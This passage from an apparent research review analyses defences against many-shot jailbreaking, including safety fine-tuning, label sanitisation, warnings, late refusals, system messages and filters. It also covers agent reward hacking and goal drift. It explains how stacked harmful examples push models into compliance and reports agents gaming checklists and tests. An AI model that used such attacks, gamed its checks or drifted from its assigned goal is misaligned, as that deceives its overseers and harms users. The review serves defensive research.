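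Imitation has more direct support for goal shifts than for reward hacking, because changing the record changed the behaviour. The few-shot meaning fits better than the token-loss meaning, since the agents continued a policy rather than a passage of text, but the evidence does not show which mechanism they used. A useful control would give a new agent the same portfolio and a neutral summary of the earlier trades. If the agent still failed to return to its goal, the inherited holdings would explain more of the drift than imitation does. If it recovered, the next test would restore the full record and disable induction heads and function vector heads separately. Qwen3-235B would suit this test, since its weights are public and it inherited drift in both simulations.

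## Trials of mitigations and what they say about the mechanism

A trial of a defence can also test an explanation, because copying, task representation and the selection of an existing behaviour call for different defences. But success is weaker evidence than it seems, because a defence can work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

### More of the usual safety training

Anil and colleagues first tested whether developers could solve the problem with more of their usual training. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, and during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving them. As training went on, the intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely with few or no examples, but the slope did not fall. This held for insults under both kinds of training and for deception under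 reinforcement learning.

All three accounts predict this result, so it does little to distinguish them. Ordinary safety training consists mostly of short conversations, which don't train a model to change how it copies or how it represents a task. On the selection account, the training makes the harmful behaviour less likely initially, but enough examples can still bring it back. Anil and colleagues concede that a higher intercept may be enough for a model with a limited context window, since even a modest rise multiplies the number of shots an attack needs.

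### Training on the attack itself

In a more informative trial, Anil and colleagues put the attack into the training data. They built prompts with one to ten examples, in which the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful. The final answer was benign in all eight combinations. They fine-tuned a model on these prompts and then tested it with up to 30 examples.

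The intercept rose again, and the slope for harmful answers stayed about the same. In contrast, benign examples made benign answers more likely before the training but had no further effect after enough of it, because the model already gave benign answers without them.

The selection account explains this asymmetry well. When benign behaviour is already nearly certain, more evidence for it changes almost nothing, whereas harmful examples can still move the model a long way. But a model that copied or represented tasks would also have little left to learn from examples of what it already does. The result mainly shows that a slope can be flat because the model has nothing left to learn from the examples, even if it can still learn.

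Anil and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. They replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, and a preference model, which scores answers, penalised the harmful ones. The intercept rose and the slope did not change. The results were qualitatively the same when the attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts.

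The rise in the intercept is harder to interpret here, because the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of benign answers rose too. Reinforcement learning changes a model's style, and a fixed test answer becomes less likely if the model would now word it differently. This could also explain some of the apparent protection against harmful answers. Anil and colleagues also checked whether the training had only made the model's probabilities more extreme, and found that this could account for just a small part of the rise.

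### A trial that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, in which the company hosting a model strips the official speaker labels from the user's input, so an attacker can imitate a dialogue only with made-up labels.

Ackerman and Panickssery's training set had about 4,000 examples. The attacks contained between 8 and 65 shots, half with official labels and half with made-up ones, and always ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Training adjusted the model only on that last answer. The rest of the set was ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles. The model could solve the puzzles only by learning from the prompt, and Ackerman and Panickssery included them to protect in-context learning in general.

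The table gives the share of answers that two other language models judged inappropriate. The attacks had 48 shots, except in the third set of harmful requests, where only 28 fitted. The training data drew on the first set and on the insults, but not on the second or third set.

| Defence | Harmful requests, set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44–46% | 29% | 21–22% | 96–97% |
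| Sanitisation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 54–73% |
| Fine-tuning | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0–3% |
| Both | 2–3% | 0% | 0–1% | 1–2% |

Sanitisation alone stopped the attack on all three sets of harmful requests but not the insults. None of the three accounts would predict such a large effect from changing the labels, as long as they are consistent within a prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to parse the unfamiliar labels. If so, the protection would shrink in more capable models. Claude 2.0 learned new labels within a few turns, and its slope on insults was about the same with them as with the official labels.

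Fine-tuning flattened the slope on all four datasets. On the second set of harmful requests, the slope reversed, so each additional harmful example made a harmful answer slightly less likely. This suggests that the model still detected the pattern and had learned to refuse in response, because a model that had only stopped learning from harmful examples would have a slope of zero.

The first set was an exception, with a slope that was flatter than before but still negative. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful answers would begin to appear at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they used. The training may therefore only have delayed the jailbreak on that set, as it did for Anil and colleagues.

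### What the training cost

If the jailbreak depends on the same mechanism as useful in-context learning, a flatter slope should come with worse performance on harmless few-shot tasks. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a task in which the model labels strings of ones and zeros as "evens" or "odds". The prompt contained between one and 64 solved examples and no instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original.

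The other side effects were small. On OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and still refused the harmful ones. Its average on MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversation out of ten, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance. It lost some style in long, friendly conversations. In side-by-side comparisons, the judges preferred the original model's answers in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model wrote fewer lists and explained less.

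This is the best evidence so far against the strongest form of Anil and colleagues' worry, that nobody can block the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning. But it doesn't show that the jailbreak and in-context learning use different mechanisms. A model could use the same attention heads to identify the pattern in the examples, then continue it if it is harmless and refuse if it is not. One algorithmic task is also a narrow test, particularly since the training set included similar puzzles.

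### Why the two training trials disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery say their fine-tuned model generalised beyond its training set only when the training data included attacks with made-up labels. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two trials, since varied formats leave the model with fewer superficial features to rely on, but the trials also differ in other ways that could matter as much.

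Prompt length is the most obvious difference between the two studies. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30, so most of the tested lengths were new to the model. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as any they tested. Their flat slopes show that a model can learn to resist attacks of a familiar length, but not what happens at 200 shots. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that an 8,192-token window is small, and suggest that training on longer attacks would help if the problem returned.

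The fitting methods also differ. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes, and such a line also becomes flatter if training raises the floor of the curve without changing the underlying rate of learning. A higher floor would be at least as good for safety, but it would mean that the model still learned from the examples as fast as before and could no longer be brought all the way to compliance. Anil and colleagues looked for a shift in the floor during their own training and found no significant one.

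In one variant, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model, on some examples, to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies, while still training it to end with an appropriate answer of its own. This was "remarkably effective" at flattening the slopes, and the answers the model generated looked good. They dropped the method because they could not rule out that the model was also learning the bad behaviour. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a model can get better at predicting another speaker's harmful text without becoming more inclined to produce such text itself, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on text prediction alone.

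### Refusals and warnings added to the prompt

Other defences change the prompt rather than the model. Anil and colleagues compared two of them on Claude 2.0, with attacks of 8 to 205 shots. One puts 20 harmful questions with refusals before the user's text. The other puts a warning before the text and a short reminder after it. The warning tells the model that the question may be an attempt to trick it or may be harmless, and that it is free to refuse.

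At 205 shots, the refusals reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warnings reduced it to 2%. The main text of the paper says that the requests came from the deception category, but an appendix says they came from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% rate without a defence is closer to the main experiment's average over the four categories at that length (59%) than to its rate for deception (73%).

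If examples add up as evidence, 20 refusals among 205 compliant answers should have only a small effect. Without the refusals, the success rate averaged over categories was 46% at 128 shots and 59% at 205, so removing 40 to 45 examples would lower it by roughly seven points, the same drop the 20 refusals produced. Each refusal therefore offset about two compliant answers. Anil and colleagues point out that a defender would have to keep adding refusals as attacks got longer, which is impractical.

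Counting examples does not explain the effect of the warnings, which contain no examples yet outperformed 20 examples of exactly the right behaviour. This favours accounts in which the model infers how it is supposed to behave, since an explicit statement can convey that more efficiently than a list of cases. Simple copying gives no reason to expect this result, because the warnings leave every repeated pattern in place. However, Anil and colleagues did not test the opening warning and the closing reminder separately, so position could matter more than content. They also left measuring any harm to ordinary use for later work.

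### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues propose SafeEnd, a defence that adds one fixed refusal example after the user's final request. The example pairs a harmful question with a short answer declining to help. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench with 32 shots.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% |
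| Ten refusals in the prompt | 55.0% |
| One refusal in the middle of the examples | 42.5% |
| One refusal after the request | 4.2% |

The undefended rate is uncertain because the paper gives the same figure for 32 and 64 shots. This makes the size of the benefit uncertain too, and a refusal at the start may have done nothing. The contrast between the three positions is unaffected because Chen and colleagues compared them at the same length.

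They derived the defence from their theory that harmful examples act like fine-tuning. In the theory, the refusal contributes an update in the opposite direction:

total shift at the request ≈ shift from the harmful examples + shift from the refusal

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the formula predicts the same result wherever the refusal is placed. But the measured rates range from 58.0% to 4.2% depending on its position.

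A second problem with the formula is that the second term of the sum is exactly zero when the refusal comes after the request, which is the only position where the defence works well. In a causal language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a later refusal cannot change the activations for the request. The term can be nonzero only when the refusal comes before the request, where the defence works badly.

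A refusal at the end can still affect the answer because it changes the activations at later positions, including the one from which the model begins to write. That position can attend to both the request and the refusal. One could revise the theory to describe the shift at that position instead, but this would still not explain why late text affects the answer so much more than early text.

Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because it produces an unusually strong and focused update. They attribute this to safety training, which they say maps many different harmful requests onto a narrow set of refusals. They do not measure the strength of these updates. If their explanation were right, a refusal at the start should also have a powerful effect, but it does not.

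### What the order effect suggests

Recency explains the results better. The refusal had more effect when fewer harmful examples followed it, as the number fell from 32 to 16 to none. Coding models likewise became much more likely to repeat an earlier attempt when researchers moved it to the end of the list. Recency also explains why the defence kept working in longer prompts. Between 32 and 256 shots, attack success rates with the refusal at the end never exceeded 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. If the refusal had to cancel the accumulated effect of all the examples, having eight times as many examples should have weakened the defence.

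All three accounts are compatible with recent examples having more influence. An induction head that favours the latest match would copy "Sorry", the opening of the most recent answer. A head that averages over examples could give more weight to the last ones. On the selection account, a refusal in the latest answer is good evidence that the assistant has started refusing.

Results on harmless requests are evidence against the copying explanation. An attention head that copies "Sorry" would do so whether or not the request is harmful, so placing a refusal just before the answer should make the model refuse harmless requests too. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. Copying should have been strongest on these prompts, because they contained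 no run of compliant answers to offset the refusal. The refusal seems instead to activate a rule about harmful requests that the model had already learned.

SafeEnd also works against attacks that do not rely on many examples. Chen and colleagues tested two that steer a conversation towards a harmful request over several turns. With the refusal added, both failed completely on all four models and both benchmarks, whereas some many-shot attacks still succeeded. If SafeEnd worked by undoing what the model had learned from harmful examples, it would have less to undo in these conversations. Its success there is more consistent with it acting as a general cue to refuse, given just as the model starts to answer.

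The final placement differs from the other two in that the refusal comes last and also follows the request. Placing a refusal between the last harmful example and the request would separate these two factors. Recency would explain the effect if this worked nearly as well as the final placement, but if it worked much less well, something about interrupting the step from request to answer would matter more. Replacing the refusal with a neutral exchange of the same length would show whether any interruption helps.

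Chen and colleagues judged harm with an automated classifier, and they list attackers who adapt to the defence as future work. The defence is a fixed piece of text, which is an obvious target for attackers to work around, so the low rates are probably a best case.

### Telling the model what the context is

If a model misbehaves because it treats its context as behaviour to follow, telling it that the context is something else should help. Liu and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which harmful examples on one topic lead to bad answers on others. Their prompts contained harmful advice and told the model to continue in the same way, either directly or with a false claim of authority. They then added a system message, which carries the developer's instructions, that labelled this text as untrusted evidence. They kept the user's message exactly the same.

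Without the system message, 40.0% to 56.2% of answers were misaligned, depending on the topic and the version. With it, no answers were misaligned in any of the four conditions, each of which had 105 answers. Zero in 105 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

In a separate check, Liu and colleagues asked the model to find a verification code that appeared only in the block, and it still succeeded, so it had not simply learned to ignore the block. A model can therefore use the contents of a text without adopting the behaviour in it. Copying and falling token loss both depend on the text the model reads, which was the same in the two conditions. The text's status changed, as it did when the same researchers presented harmful answers as documents instead of demonstrations.

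Liu and colleagues are careful about what they conclude from the trial. The system message identifies the source of the text but also outranks the instruction in the user's message, so obedience to the higher-ranking instruction could explain the whole effect. They did not test optimised attacks or attacks spread over several turns. The prompts were also much shorter than a typical many-shot jailbreak, and the trial measured bad advice in reply to harmless questions, not compliance with harmful requests. Testing the same message in front of 200 harmful examples would be simple and useful.

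### Suppressing heads or directions inside the model

The copying and task accounts both suggest a more direct defence, which is to find and suppress the responsible components. How much this would harm useful in-context learning depends on which components they are. The ablations on harmless tasks suggest that disabling function vector heads would remove much of the benefit of examples, while disabling induction heads would mainly impair the learning of new patterns. The most encouraging precedent is the removal of five heads from GPT-J, which reduced the imitation of false examples with little loss of performance, though only on classification tasks.

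Ackerman and Panickssery tried activation steering against the jailbreak itself rather than in-context learning. They reasoned that a model might resist if it could better tell its own text from a user's, so they used vectors that represent this distinction. One came from earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing. The others came from differences between user and assistant activations, taken either at the labels or in the text belonging to each.

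They varied the layer and the strength, but every version of the intervention was either too weak to affect the jailbreak or disrupted both the jailbreak and normal in-context processing. This is consistent with the two sharing a mechanism, but a crude intervention on any important part of a model could have the same result. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning, so that the model could adapt to them, did not reliably improve on fine-tuning alone. The model could learn to use the vectors to identify who had written a piece of text, but this skill did not carry over to refusing many-shot attacks.

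There is also a theoretical reason to expect only modest benefits from steering. In the model of Bigelow and colleagues, steering acts like a change of prior, so a jailbreak would need more examples, but each example would contribute as much as before. To reduce each example's contribution, a defence would have to act on the route from the examples to the answer. So far, the defences that seem to do this only for harmful examples have used training or instructions rather than direct changes to the model's internals.

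### Length limits and filters

Limiting the context window is a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. In their summary of the work, Anil and colleagues call this the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but reject it because users would lose the benefit of long inputs. A shorter window would still allow some attacks, because about 8,000 tokens were enough to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It protects only against behaviours that need prompts longer than the limit, and these behaviours differ from model to model.

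An input filter looks for the attack before the model reads the prompt. The same summary reports more success with methods that classify and modify prompts, and cites the fall from 61% to 2%. In the full paper, that fall is the result for the warnings, which Anil and colleagues added to every prompt in the trial, so it doesn't show how well a classifier works.

Chen and colleagues tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, which suits attacks made of gibberish. It reduced the attack success rate on Llama only from 63.5% to 56.5%, presumably because harmful dialogues are fluent. A classifier that judges meaning has a better chance of catching a many-shot jailbreak, because the prompt contains little harmless text to dilute the harmful examples.

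An output filter reads only the answer, so it applies equally whether the model produced that answer by copying, task learning or selecting a behaviour. Anil and colleagues' experiments include an informal demonstration, in which Claude 2.0 judged the answers it had given under attack with 98% accuracy. The model could therefore recognise, in a fresh context, harmful answers that it had written in a long one. This fits the view that examples change which behaviour a model adopts but not its knowledge of what is harmful.

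Accuracy of 98% would not be enough for a deployed filter. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the filter wrongly blocked 2% of harmless answers, it would block about 20 harmless answers for every harmful one. Filters also require extra computation, and an output filter has to hold back text until it has processed enough to classify it.

### Mitigations for agents

An agent's context is largely a record of its own actions, so the defences concern what goes into that record and how long it stays there. The experiments on reward hacking and goal drift were designed to explain these failures rather than to test defences, but some of their comparisons show what a defence might achieve.

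Limiting feedback should reduce hacking if models need repeated scores or failures to discover a shortcut. The checklist and coding experiments support this, since models hacked less in single attempts and short runs. However, limiting feedback also sacrifices legitimate improvements, and it cannot eliminate hacking, since GPT-4o occasionally gamed the checklist on its first attempt.

Clearing the context should help most if the agent is imitating itself. In Kwon and colleagues' programming experiments, agents repeated earlier attempts less often after a fresh start, and slightly less often still with written summaries. A summary therefore looks better than a reset, because it keeps a record of what the agent has tried. But repeating an old program is not necessarily reward hacking, and clearing or summarizing the context might not prevent a shortcut that the agent can rediscover from the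 task.

A reset also doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions. In the trading simulation, an agent that forgot its profit-seeking phase would still own the shares it had bought. If the summary omitted why it had bought them, the agent might have less reason to sell.

Restating the goal is the easiest measure, and the trading experiments directly support it, since more forceful or clearer instructions reduced drift. However, a forceful statement at the start did not protect every agent that had to return to its goal after pursuing another one. Late text had a strong effect in Chen and colleagues' trial, which suggests repeating the goal near the end of the context, just before each decision, instead of relying on a statement tens of thousands of tokens earlier. This extrapolates from jailbreaks to agents, but it would be easy to test.

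None of these measures addresses the cause of reward hacking that comes from reasoning about the objective. The remedy is to fix the objective by correcting faulty tests, hiding some tests, or denying the agent access to the files that record its success. This requires work on each task, but it is the only defence on this list that would still be useful if the agent had no memory.

### The accounts and their mitigations

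| Account | Implied mitigation | Evidence from trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of repeated text | Strip speaker labels, break up patterns or disable induction heads | Stripping labels stopped harmful answers but not most insults for Ackerman and Panickssery; a small model's weakness may explain the success | Low for labels; disabling heads would impair learning of new patterns |
| Representation of the harmful task | Train the model to refuse when it recognises the pattern, or suppress the representation | Training flattened the slope for Ackerman and Panickssery but not for Anil and colleagues; no trial suppressed function vector heads under attack | Small changes of style after training; suppression would probably damage few-shot learning |
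| Selection of an existing behaviour | Safety training, or a strong cue for the intended behaviour | Training raised the intercept; warnings cut success to 2%; one late refusal cut it to 4.2% for Chen and colleagues | Little measured cost for the late refusal; unmeasured for the warnings |
| Context taken as behaviour to follow | A system message that marks the context as evidence | No misaligned answers in 420 for Liu and colleagues, but in a test of emergent misalignment | The model could still use facts from the context |
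| An agent's imitation of its own record | Summaries or resets | Less repetition of earlier programs; no direct measurement of reward hacking | Loss of useful detail; earlier actions remain in force |
| An agent's reasoning about a flawed objective | Better tests and fewer accessible shortcuts; shorter feedback loops | Less gaming in single attempts and shorter runs | Work on each task; fewer honest improvements |
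| None required | Input and output filters, shorter context windows | A filter for improbable text barely helped; Claude 2.0 recognised 98% of answers correctly in a separate context | Blocked harmless answers, delay, and loss of long inputs |
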